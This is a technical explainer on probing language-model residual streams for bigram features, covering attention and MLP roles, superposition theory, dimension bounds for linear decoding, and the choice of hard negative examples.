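# Testing whether token pairs are linearly accessible in a language model's residual stream with logistic-regression probes

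## What is a bigram feature, and where in the model would it be?

A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens, the units of text on which a language model operates. A bigram feature is a yes-or-no property of a position in a text: it is true where the current token is *b* and the token before it is *a*, and false everywhere else. In the sentence "she applied for social security last year", the feature for the pair "social" + "security" is true at "security" and at no other position. Researchers who study the internals of language models use such features to find out what information a model's activations carry, and in what form. (The activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text.)

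Researchers usually test for a token pair with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in a vector of activations by a weight, adds up the products and predicts that the pair is present if the total passes a threshold. They fit the weights to labelled examples, here by logistic regression, and leave the model unchanged. If the probe classifies new text correctly, the pair is linearly accessible, at least in the weak sense that a weighted sum is enough to detect it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes this from linear representation, in which the model encodes the feature as a fixed vector in the activations.

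If a model stores "the previous token is *social*" and "the current token is *security*" as two separate facts, a linear probe can detect the pair even though nothing in the model represents the pair itself. To judge whether the model also represents the pair, we need to know how information about both tokens gets into the same vector.

### Tokens and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model still often used in this kind of research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word is usually one token, but rarer words are split into several, sometimes in odd places. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which is split into "Liber" and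 "tarian". The split can also depend on spacing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but is split into "Har" and "vard" without one.

Each token then becomes a vector, its embedding, and that vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. A transformer layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network). Each part takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. The stream is therefore a running total, which is how Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it. After layer $\ell$, at position $i$, it is

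$$x_i^{(\ell)} = e(t_i) + \sum_{k \le \ell} \left( \mathrm{attn}_i^{(k)} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{(k)} \right)$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $e(t_i)$ its embedding. (Some models also add a vector for the position itself.) The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special status: one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So a feature in the residual stream would in general be a direction rather than a single coordinate, and this is why a probe weighs all the coordinates together.

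An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, a head takes a weighted average of the vectors at positions up to and including $i$, passes it through a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, its output is

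$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The weights $a_{i,j}$ sum to one and depend on the contents of both positions. Only the heads move information from one position to another.

An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. The entries just after the nonlinear function are the layer's neurons. Because the function acts on each entry individually, the rotation argument doesn't apply to neurons, and a single neuron is more likely to mean something on its own than a single coordinate of the residual stream.

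### Why researchers read the pair at its second token

Written formally, the bigram feature for tokens *a* and *b* is an indicator on positions:

$$f_{a,b}(i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_{i-1} = a \text{ and } t_i = b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The position $i$ is that of the second token because the condition $j \le i$ in the attention formula prevents any head from bringing in information from a later position. At "social", the residual stream is identical at every layer whether the next word is "security", "media" or "distancing", so a probe there could do no better than guess from how often "security" follows in similar text. At "security", the embedding already identifies the current token, but attention has to bring in the identity of the previous one.

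Heads that do this are easy to find. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to particular relative positions, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a head forms the first half of a two-head circuit that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, the circuit makes "B" more likely. The second head locates the earlier "B" by attending to a position whose *previous* token was "A", which it can do only if the first head has already copied information about the previous token into every position. Keeping the previous token readable therefore helps a model continue repeated sequences, whether or not the model recognises any particular pair.

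Some of this copying is selective. Kamoda and colleagues found, from the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer alone, that its heads favour nearby positions and that some also favour tokens that go with the current one. With "Jackson" as the current token, one head gives some of its highest scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". That head ranked the tokens that combine with the current one above the rest with an average AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance; several other heads did no better than chance. The current token can therefore affect how strongly a head copies the previous one, which makes the result a little more than two independent copies.

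### Where the two tokens combine

An MLP neuron can detect that both tokens of a pair are present. Let $p$ be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be 1 if the current token is "security" and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\ p + c - 1)$ gives 1 for "social security" and 0 for every other combination. Real neurons are much messier, and most in early layers respond to many unrelated phrases. But this computation needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias, and Gurnee and colleagues found that combination concentrated in the early layers of Pythia, a family of open models. Each Pythia layer runs its attention block and MLP in parallel, so layer 0 neurons depend only on the current token. Layer 1 is therefore the earliest layer where a neuron could respond to a pair.

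The best causal evidence on what each component contributes comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026). The researchers took English words that are single tokens for Llama 2-7B, a 32-layer model, and split each into two artificial pieces, such as "po" + "or" for "poor" and "err" + "or" for "error". The model sometimes recovers the whole word, meaning that its late-layer activations resemble those for the intact token. The researchers then copied one component's output at the second piece from a successful run into a failed one, and measured how far the late-layer activations moved towards the successful run's word.

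When the two words shared their second piece, transplanting the layer 1 attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component at any layer. When they shared their first piece (as "folder" and "food" share "fo"), the same transplant closed 1%, while transplanting the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the current piece. The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6–30% of the layers. They took one to five layers in models with rotary position encodings, now the common design, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each absolute position.

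Ordinary neighbouring words behave differently from these word fragments. When Busigin and Pinter ran the attention transplant on sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure. Information about "the" does reach "cat", but much less depends on it. The model probably keeps many everyday pairs as two separate tokens in the residual stream, with little or no merging, but fuses the pieces of a split word.

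Besides the residual stream and the neurons, a bigram feature could be in an auxiliary network trained on the model's activations. Neurons respond to mixtures of things, probably because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. To separate these mixtures, researchers train an auxiliary network with many units, only a few of which can be active at once. If the network reconstructs the model's activations, it is called a sparse autoencoder, and if it reproduces an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, it is called a transcoder. The units of both are called dictionary features. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, has 10,240 neurons per layer, while the public transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examine for it in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* have about 262,000 units.

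Token pairs appeared in such dictionaries early on. *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, a 2023 blog post, reported that most of the dictionary features in a small Pythia model's residual stream represented single words or combinations such as "not" with "'t", and that removing one of these features changed the model's bigram statistics. One feature was active on the word after "and". A commenter suggested that it might represent only "the previous token is *and*", which would make it half of a pair. The post's author mostly agreed, but replied that deleting the word before "and" sometimes had a significant effect too.

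### Three things called a bigram

"Bigram statistics" in that last example does not mean the bigram feature, and the literature uses one word for both. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), whose textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* is a standard introduction, admit to "a bit of terminological ambiguity" here. A bigram is a two-word sequence, and it is also a model that predicts the next word from the current one alone. In the predictive sense the basic quantity is a ratio of counts:

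$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(ab)}{C(a)}$$

In a corpus of questions that people asked a restaurant guide in Berkeley, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is about 0.33.

A transformer with no layers can hold bigram statistics. It maps the current token to an embedding and the embedding directly to scores for the next token, and Elhage and colleagues show that the best it can do is approximate the bigram log-probabilities. In larger models, the same direct path still helps with facts such as "Obama" often following "Barack". In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) look for the parts of trained models that suffice for such predictions, and they use "bigram" in this predictive sense throughout. The statistic is relevant at "Barack", where it depends on that one token and concerns the next, whereas the bigram feature depends on two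 tokens the model has already taken in and so becomes true at "Obama".

Bigrams also get confused with words or phrases that span several tokens and mean more than their parts, such as "social security" or "Libertarian". Researchers call the process that assembles such units detokenization. But "of the" is a bigram with no meaning of its own to assemble, and many words are not bigrams because they take three or more tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues probed neurons for token pairs, they picked 21 compounds like "prime factors", whose two words mean something quite different together than apart. Merging is most useful for pairs like these, so success with them need not extend to "of the".

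### Why token pairs make a good test case

A bigram feature can be labeled exactly. A computer compares two token IDs in the text with the two IDs that define the bigram, so it can label a billion positions without error or human annotators. The labels are exact for tokens but not for words. "Harvard" with and without a leading space gives different tokens, so one phrase may correspond to several bigram features. Most other features that researchers want to find in a model are harder to label. Gurnee and colleagues discuss a probe for whether a name belongs to a politician. If the negative examples are random words, the probe may detect "is a person" instead, and if all the examples are names, it may detect "is about politics". They also faced the question of what counts as French when they studied neurons that respond to French text.

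A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs (50,257²). Even a residual stream with 10,000 dimensions would have about 250,000 pairs per dimension, so a model cannot give every pair its own dimension or neuron. If it stores pairs as units at all, it has to store them in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues argue that pairs are unusually well suited to this because only one can occur at a given position. Overlapping directions interfere mainly when several features are active at once.

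After the first token of a text, some bigram feature is true at every position, but any particular one is almost always false. Most of the 2.5 billion pairs hardly occur. Even in Jurafsky and Martin's table of counts for eight words from the restaurant corpus, chosen because they go together, half of the 64 cells are zero. This rarity makes pairs a demanding test for methods said to recover fine-grained features, which random samples of text easily miss. It also limits which pairs can be tested. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted 30.9 million different phrase bigrams in a billion tokens of web text, but only 11,614 occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough negative examples, so more than 99.9% were excluded before probing.

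## What does it mean for a feature to be linearly accessible?

Linear accessibility can mean that a weighted sum of the activations gives the feature's value to within some error, or only that the sum falls on the correct side of a threshold. A logistic-regression probe tests for the correct side of a threshold, but much of the theory is about recovering the value. Activations can meet one definition without meeting the other.

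### Features as functions of text

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng, treats a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so its value depends only on the text and not on any model. For a bigram feature, the text ends at the current token.

Let $z_i(\ell)$ be the value of feature $i$ on the text $\ell$, and let $f(\ell)$ be the model's activations at the last token, a vector with $d$ entries. (The letters follow the paper, so the bigram feature written $f_{a,b}$ earlier is now one of the $z_i$.) A set of $m$ features is linearly represented if

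$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i = A\,z(\ell)$$

Here $a_i$, the representation vector of feature $i$, is the direction that the feature adds to the activations. These vectors are the columns of the matrix $A$.

Linear accessibility is a condition on the readout. Feature $i$ is linearly accessible within error $\varepsilon$, on a set $S$ of texts, if there is a probe vector $b_i$ such that

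$$\left|\langle b_i, f(\ell)\rangle - z_i(\ell)\right| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \ell \text{ in } S$$

The angle brackets stand for the probe's weighted sum.

Researchers have often treated linear representation and linear accessibility as the same condition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", since a neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum and could select the feature in a single step. But a feature can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. Suppose a one-dimensional layer represents three token pairs as the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and only one pair is true at a time. The pairs are linearly represented, but no threshold picks out the middle one, because any cut-off that admits 2 also admits 1 or 3. A decoder that checks whether the number is close to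 2 is right every time. The same thing happens in more dimensions whenever one pair's vector is a weighted average of other pairs' vectors.

Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on which features are on the list. Exactly one bigram is true at each position, so any activation that depends only on the last two tokens fits the equation if we let $a_i$ be the activation that pair $i$ produces. This includes an additive code, which sums one vector for each token and contains nothing specific to the pair. The condition is informative only if the list also includes the single-token features, "the previous token is *social*" and "the current token is *security*", because the pair must then add its own direction to theirs.

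In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a reason why a model might store a feature for each token rather than one for the pair. They imagine someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk and has to describe the view with a small vocabulary. The single word "sidewalktree" would save space. But describing a tree on its own would then require a second word meaning "no sidewalk", and the vocabulary would be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk". The tokens of most bigrams also often occur apart, so the same limit on vocabulary would favour token features over pair features.

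### Values, thresholds and nonlinear decoders

If a yes-or-no feature is coded as 1 or 0, recovering its value to within any error below one half is enough to classify it, because positives will read above 0.5 and negatives below. But a probe can classify perfectly without recovering the value closely. Suppose its weighted sum is 5.1 whenever the pair is present and anywhere from 3.0 to 4.9 when it is absent. A threshold of 5 classifies every case correctly, but no matter how we shift and rescale the sum, some readings will be off by about 0.45 or more.

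Logistic regression only needs a threshold on the weighted sum that separates texts with the feature from texts without it. It adds a constant to the sum and passes the result through an increasing function to get a probability. An increasing function can't change which of two texts scores higher, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses this to prove that adding a constant and applying an increasing function don't let a linear probe separate any texts it couldn't already separate.

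*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features in one dimension that shows how far the criteria can diverge. Each feature is present independently with probability $p$, and the activation is $h = z_1 - z_2$. The best linear prediction of $z_1$ explains exactly half of its variance, however rare the features are. With $p = 0.01$, it predicts 0.51 when only the first feature is present, 0.01 when neither is, and −0.49 when only the second is. A decoder that replaces negative values of $h$ with zero explains about 99% of the variance. It fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out.

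Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe need not mean that the feature is absent. This is true for a probe that predicts the feature's value. But a logistic-regression probe would do very well on these activations, because the rule "$h$ is above 0.5" misclassifies the first feature only when both features are present, which happens at one position in 10,000. For the three pairs stored as 1, 2 and 3, a threshold also fails, and only a nonlinear decoder works.

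Accessibility on one set of texts $S$ does not guarantee accessibility on another, because a probe can rely on which features happen to occur together in its training examples. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study this with artificial features in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Their training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, and they test on the held-out combination of 1 and 3. A linear probe can be perfect on the training combinations and fail on the new one. Similarly, if a bigram probe works on news articles, the token pair is linearly accessible there but may not be in source code.

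### Interference between features

If the features are linearly represented, the reading of probe $i$ splits into two parts:

$$\langle b_i, f(\ell)\rangle = z_i(\ell)\,\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j(\ell)\,\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

The first part is the signal. The sum that follows is interference: each other feature present in the text moves the reading up or down, by an amount that depends on how strongly probe $i$ responds to that feature's representation vector. (Real activations also contain a remainder that no feature on the list accounts for, and the probe picks up some of that too.)

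A small example shows how a probe can remove interference between features. Let the pair "social security" have the representation vector $(1, 0)$ and the topic "government" have $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. If the probe for the pair uses the pair's own vector, $(1, 0)$, its output is 1 when only the pair is present, 0.6 when only the topic is present, and 1.6 when both are present. The probe vector $(1, -0.75)$ removes this interference because its output is still 1 for the pair but $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$ for the topic. Similarly, the probe vector $(0, 1.25)$ gives 1 for the topic and 0 for the pair.

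So two features can have overlapping representation vectors and still be perfectly accessible. Each feature's probe vector needs to be orthogonal, or nearly orthogonal, to the representation vectors of the *other* features. In $d$ dimensions, probes can cancel all the interference for up to $d$ features, provided that no feature's representation vector is a linear combination of the others. With more than $d$ features, no set of probes can cancel all the interference at once, and the question is how small it can be.

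### Why the probe vector is not the representation vector

In the example, the probe gives a weight of −0.75 to a coordinate where the pair's representation vector is zero. A nonzero weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pair is stored in that coordinate.

Neuroscientists encountered the problem earlier with classifiers of brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one measurement channel that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second that records only the heartbeat. The best readout subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both equally large weights, although the second contains none of the brain signal. In another example, two experimental conditions differ only in the first channel, but the optimal classifier gives the second channel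 twice the weight of the first because the noise in the two channels is correlated. Cancelling that noise raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92.

For linear readouts, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data corrects this. In the second example, it turns the weights $(1, 2)$ into a vector proportional to $(1, 0)$, which correctly points to the first channel alone. The same step would convert the weights of a bigram probe into an estimate of what changes in the residual stream when the pair is present. The estimate would isolate the pair's own vector only if nothing else varied with the pair. But "social security" appears more often in texts about government, so the estimate would also include part of the topic's vector.

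The two vectors can differ much more than this. In Proposition 9 of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the construction starts from one vector $c_i$ for each feature, all nearly orthogonal to one another, and then sets

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*$$

All representation vectors share the component $a^*$, and all probe vectors share $b^*$. These components are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every $c_i$, so the probes hardly respond to the shared part of the activations. If $\lambda$ is about 10, any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, as do any two probe vectors. The probes still recover every value, even though each feature's probe vector and representation vector have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01.

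This arrangement requires many dimensions. The number used in the proof grows with $(1+\lambda)^4$, which is roughly 14,000 here. The arrangement also needs long vectors. Proposition 11 shows that if all probe and representation vectors have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and different features must have nearly orthogonal vectors. When those conditions don't hold, a probe vector can be used to read the pair, but adding it to the activations is a different intervention from adding the representation vector, which matters for tests of causal use.

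### How many dimensions are enough?

The width a layer needs depends on the decoder and on how many features are active (nonzero) at once. Let $k$ be the largest number of features active on any one text.

Nonlinear decoders need the fewest dimensions. Peng and colleagues build their theory on this weaker kind of access, in which *any* function may recover $z$ from $Az$. At first sight recovery looks impossible with more features than dimensions, since infinitely many vectors $z$ then give the same activation. Sparsity resolves this. Two different vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries each have a difference with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If $A$ never maps such a difference to zero, no two sparse vectors can share an activation. The usual sufficient condition, called restricted isometry, requires $A$ to roughly preserve the length of every vector with $2k$ or fewer nonzero entries.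 Random matrices satisfy it with high probability once $d$ is of order

$$k \log(m/k)$$

The logarithm reflects the number of ways to choose $k$ active features out of $m$, which is very roughly $(m/k)^k$. The decoder finds $z$ by selecting the vector whose entries have the smallest total absolute value among all those that would produce the observed activation.

Spreading the vectors far apart isn't enough for this. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. If only one feature is active, a simple decoder identifies it exactly. But the three vectors sum to zero, so a text with all three features equally active has the same representation as a text with none, and no decoder can tell them apart. The guarantee also assumes that the decoder is given $A$, which nobody knows for a trained model. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave a nonlinear decoder the true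 representation vectors, it recovered new combinations of features almost perfectly. The same decoder did badly with the vectors that sparse autoencoders learned from the activations, which pointed in substantially wrong directions.

**Linear decoding of every combination.** A linear decoder must use the same probe vectors whichever features are active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough for such a decoder to recover all $m$ feature values within a fixed error, for every combination of $k$ active features.

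The construction is simple. Fill each representation vector with random entries of $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, and use the same vector as the probe. The overlap of two such vectors is an average of $d$ random signs, and the chance that it exceeds $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs of features. Adding up this chance over all of them shows that every overlap stays below $\mu$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

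$$d = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(2\ln m - \ln \delta\right)$$

With $k$ features active, the total interference is below $k\mu$. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ keeps it below $\varepsilon$. Since $d$ depends on $1/\mu^2$, it then depends on $k^2/\varepsilon^2$.

The paper also proves that a width of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ is necessary, so no other construction could do much better. The proof uses a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$, the response of probe $i$ to feature $j$. For the probes to work well, the diagonal entries must be near 1 and the others must be small. The table's rank is at most $d$ because the vectors $b_i$ and $a_j$ have $d$ dimensions, but a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon implies that a table so close to the identity matrix must have high rank. If $d$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore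 contains two that interfere by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and connections, then implies that some probe responds by more than $\varepsilon/k$ in magnitude to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so a text with exactly $k$ of these same-sign features active changes the probe's reading by more than $\varepsilon$.

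Classifying yes-or-no features by a threshold is an easier task for the probes, but it still requires the same order of width when several features are active.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap between linear and nonlinear decoding with an example of a million features, 100 of them active at once. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear decoding and about 20,000 for linear decoding, and a typical model width of 4,096 lies between them. Both numbers leave out constants that the theorems don't specify, so they show how the requirements scale but not what a 4,096-dimensional model can do.

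**Linear decoding of one combination.** The factor $k^2$ comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With random directions, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the total from $k$ features grows like $\sqrt{k}$. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this to show that a width of order $k \log m$ suffices with high probability if the set of active features is fixed in advance. Without noise, the condition is

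$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The proof bounds the chance that interference on one feature exceeds $\varepsilon$, then sums this bound over all $m$ features. A closely related approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare, in simulations with 2 to 24 active features and 40,000 trials per setting.

This result comes with a weaker guarantee. It covers only one set of active features, chosen before the directions are drawn, and some of the huge number of other sets may still fail. It also assumes that the directions are random, and training gives no reason to expect that. Vompa mentions that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can share similar directions, so that the presence of one makes the other easier to read. The same overlap would make them harder to read in a text about Christmas in July. Vompa calls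 the connection between the theorem and real language models speculative.

### The bigram case

Bigrams alone are the easiest case, because exactly one is true at each position and so $k = 1$. GPT-2's vocabulary gives $m \approx 2.5$ billion ordered pairs. Allow overlaps of up to $\mu = 0.25$ and a failure probability of $\delta = 0.01$. Then $2/\mu^2 = 32$, $2 \ln m \approx 43.28$ and $-\ln \delta \approx 4.61$, and the random construction needs

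$$d \approx 32 \times 47.88 \approx 1{,}530$$

dimensions. At every position the probe for the true pair would read exactly 1, and the probes for the other 2.5 billion pairs would all read between −0.25 and 0.25. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has plenty of room for this.

The number of pairs has little effect on the width because only its logarithm enters the calculation. If the model stored just the 30.9 million pairs that Shabalin and Piotrowski counted, the width would fall only to about 1,250.

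The number of simultaneously active features matters much more, and a residual stream carries information about the topic, the grammar of the sentence and much else besides bigrams. Nobody knows how many features are active at a typical position, so the 5 and 20 in the table are only illustrations. Every entry in the table assumes no noise and uses $m = 2.5$ billion, an error of 0.25 and a failure probability of 0.01.

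| Active features | Width that suffices for every combination | Width that suffices for one fixed combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,530 | 860 |
| 5 | 38,300 | 4,310 |
| 20 | 613,000 | 17,200 |

With 20 active features, guaranteeing accuracy for every combination takes $20^2 = 400$ times as many dimensions as for one active feature. That is about 613,000 dimensions, far more than any residual stream mentioned so far has. The largest models could meet the high-probability requirement of about 17,200 dimensions, but noise raises it. If noise takes up half of the allowed error of 0.25, the width needed to control interference quadruples to about 69,000.

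All of these widths are sufficient, but none is known to be necessary. For bigrams alone, the necessary width can be far smaller. If 2.5 billion vectors, one for each pair, are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others, so two dimensions are enough to classify every pair by a threshold. No real model could use this arrangement, because the readings for neighbouring pairs would differ by about $3 \times 10^{-18}$, which is less than the rounding error of standard 64-bit arithmetic. Recovering the values to within 0.25 is harder, and Alon's theorem implies that the width must then grow at least in proportion to $\log m$.

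A model might also need less than the table suggests when more features are active. The proofs use generous estimates at several steps, and the requirement covers every combination of features, including those that never occur in text. Training can arrange directions so that features that often appear together interfere little.

The widths also don't predict how well a particular probe will do. The theorems require all $m$ features to be readable at once, while an experiment usually tests a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, one probe at a time. A narrow model could represent "social security" with a direction that almost nothing else overlaps, even if millions of rarer pairs are unreadable. Training also may not have made every pair readable, even in a model wide enough to fit them all.

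## How are the positive and negative examples chosen?

Researchers train a probe on positions labelled positive, where the token pair is present, and negative, where it is absent. They find positives by searching a corpus for the two token IDs. Choosing negatives takes more thought because they determine what researchers can conclude from a high score.

### Why random negatives fail

The obvious approach is to draw the negatives at random from all other positions. Suppose *b* is one token in 10,000, and *a* precedes 5% of its occurrences, so that the pair occurs at one position in 200,000. A detector that ignores the previous token and responds to every *b* gives every positive a score of 1. It gives 0 to every negative except the 0.0095% in which *b* follows some other token. With ties counted as half, its AUC is

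$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.000095) \approx 0.99995$$

But in running text only 5% of its detections would be correct.

The test data would probably not reveal the problem. A sample of 1,600 random negatives contains 0.15 occurrences of *b* on average, and about 86% of such samples contain none, so the detector looks perfect on them. A probe on the token embeddings could therefore seem to detect the pair, even though no attention block has yet brought in the previous token.

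Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar case, a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of arXiv papers. It had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on paper titles. Most of the rest were on section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, measured how much the choice of negatives matters for probes that detect harmful requests. They trained logistic-regression probes on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using English prompts, and tested them in nine other languages. With ordinary instructions as negatives (easy negatives), the AUC was 0.977 or higher in every language. With harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (hard negatives), the AUC was 0.997 in English but 0.561 in Amharic. The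 best layer also changed, from layer 13 to layer 23 of 28. Hard negatives don't always lower the score, but in this study they showed a large difference between languages that didn't appear with easy negatives.

### Two published recipes

The negatives most easily confused with a positive contain one token of the pair. For a pair *a b* such as "social security", a missing-first negative contains *b* without *a* before it, as in "national security". A missing-second negative contains *a* followed by another token, as in "social media". In a missing-second negative, the probe reads the token after *a* (here "media"), so that *a* is one position back, as it is in a positive. A probe that detects only the current token misclassifies missing-first negatives, and one that detects only the previous token misclassifies missing-second negatives.

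Gurnee and colleagues used both types. They started with the top thousand alphabetical bigrams in the test portion of the Pile, the collection of text that Pythia's developers trained it on. They kept a pair only if each word predicted the other with a probability below 0.3, to make the task less trivial. They then chose 21 pairs by hand, including "living room", "credit card" and "blood pressure". For each pair they collected excerpts of 24 tokens: 2,000 that end with the pair, 4,000 that end with *a* and a different second token, and 4,000 that end with *b* after a different first token. The probe reads the activations at the last token. (The paper's summary statistics imply about 8,000 excerpts per pair, not 10,000, but positives are one fifth of the data in both versions.)

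The limit of 0.3 also ensures that there are enough hard negatives. At least 70% of each word's occurrences are outside the pair, so the corpus contains more than twice as many negatives of each type as positives.

Shabalin and Piotrowski automated the selection to test many more pairs. From the 11,614 pairs that were frequent enough and had enough negatives available, they took the 1,500 with the highest pointwise mutual information. The text came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Each pair has 1,600 positives, 800 missing-first negatives and 800 missing-second negatives. Both teams used their datasets to probe MLP neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski also probed transcoder features. The same examples would work for the residual stream, because the labels depend only on the text.

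### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed it as a measure of word association. It is defined as

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

In a sample of 50 million words from Wikipedia, "San" occurs 5,237 times, "Francisco" 2,477 times and "San Francisco" 1,779 times. If the words were independent, the pair would occur $5{,}237 \times 2{,}477 / 50{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.26$ times. It actually occurs about 6,860 times as often, so its PMI is $\log_2 6{,}860 \approx 12.7$. A PMI of zero means the pair occurs exactly as often as it would if the words were independent, and a negative PMI means it occurs less often.

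The 1,500 selected pairs have PMIs from 5.26 to 14.30. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't give the base of the logarithm, but it is probably 2. With natural logarithms, a pair that occurs at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens could not have a PMI above 12.7, even if neither word ever occurred outside the pair. If the base is 2, the selected pairs occur between about 38 and 20,000 times as often as chance predicts.

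The two recipes treat predictable pairs in opposite ways. In the Wikipedia sample, "Francisco" follows 34% of the occurrences of "San", and "San" precedes 72% of the occurrences of "Francisco". Gurnee and colleagues' 0.3 limit would exclude this pair, but its high PMI would put it near the top of Shabalin and Piotrowski's list. Shabalin and Piotrowski limit predictability only by requiring enough negative examples.

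### A probe that reads one token scores 0.75

Hard negatives lower the score of a single-token detector, but not to 0.5. Let $m_1$ be the share of negatives that are missing-first and $m_2$ the share that are missing-second. A probe that reads only the current token gives the same score to a positive and a missing-first negative, which counts as half a success. It ranks a positive above every missing-second negative. The probe therefore loses half a point on a fraction $m_1$ of the comparisons, and the same argument applies to a probe that reads only the previous token:

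$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{current}} = 1 - \frac{m_1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{previous}} = 1 - \frac{m_2}{2}$$

With equal numbers of the two types, both AUCs are 0.75. This baseline applies to both recipes because AUC does not depend on the number of positives. An AUC of 0.80 for a pair is therefore barely above what a probe can reach using one token alone.

No other mixture does better. If all negatives are one of these two types, the two AUCs add up to 1.5, so one of them is always at least 0.75. Negatives with neither token raise the baseline, because both single-token probes rank them correctly:

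| Missing-first | Missing-second | Neither token | AUC, current token only | AUC, previous token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.975 | 0.975 |

The F1 score, which Gurnee and colleagues use as their main measure, also depends on the share of positives. On their mixture, a single-token probe that finds every positive has a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. On the mixture of Shabalin and Piotrowski, the same probe would have a precision of two thirds and an F1 of 0.8.

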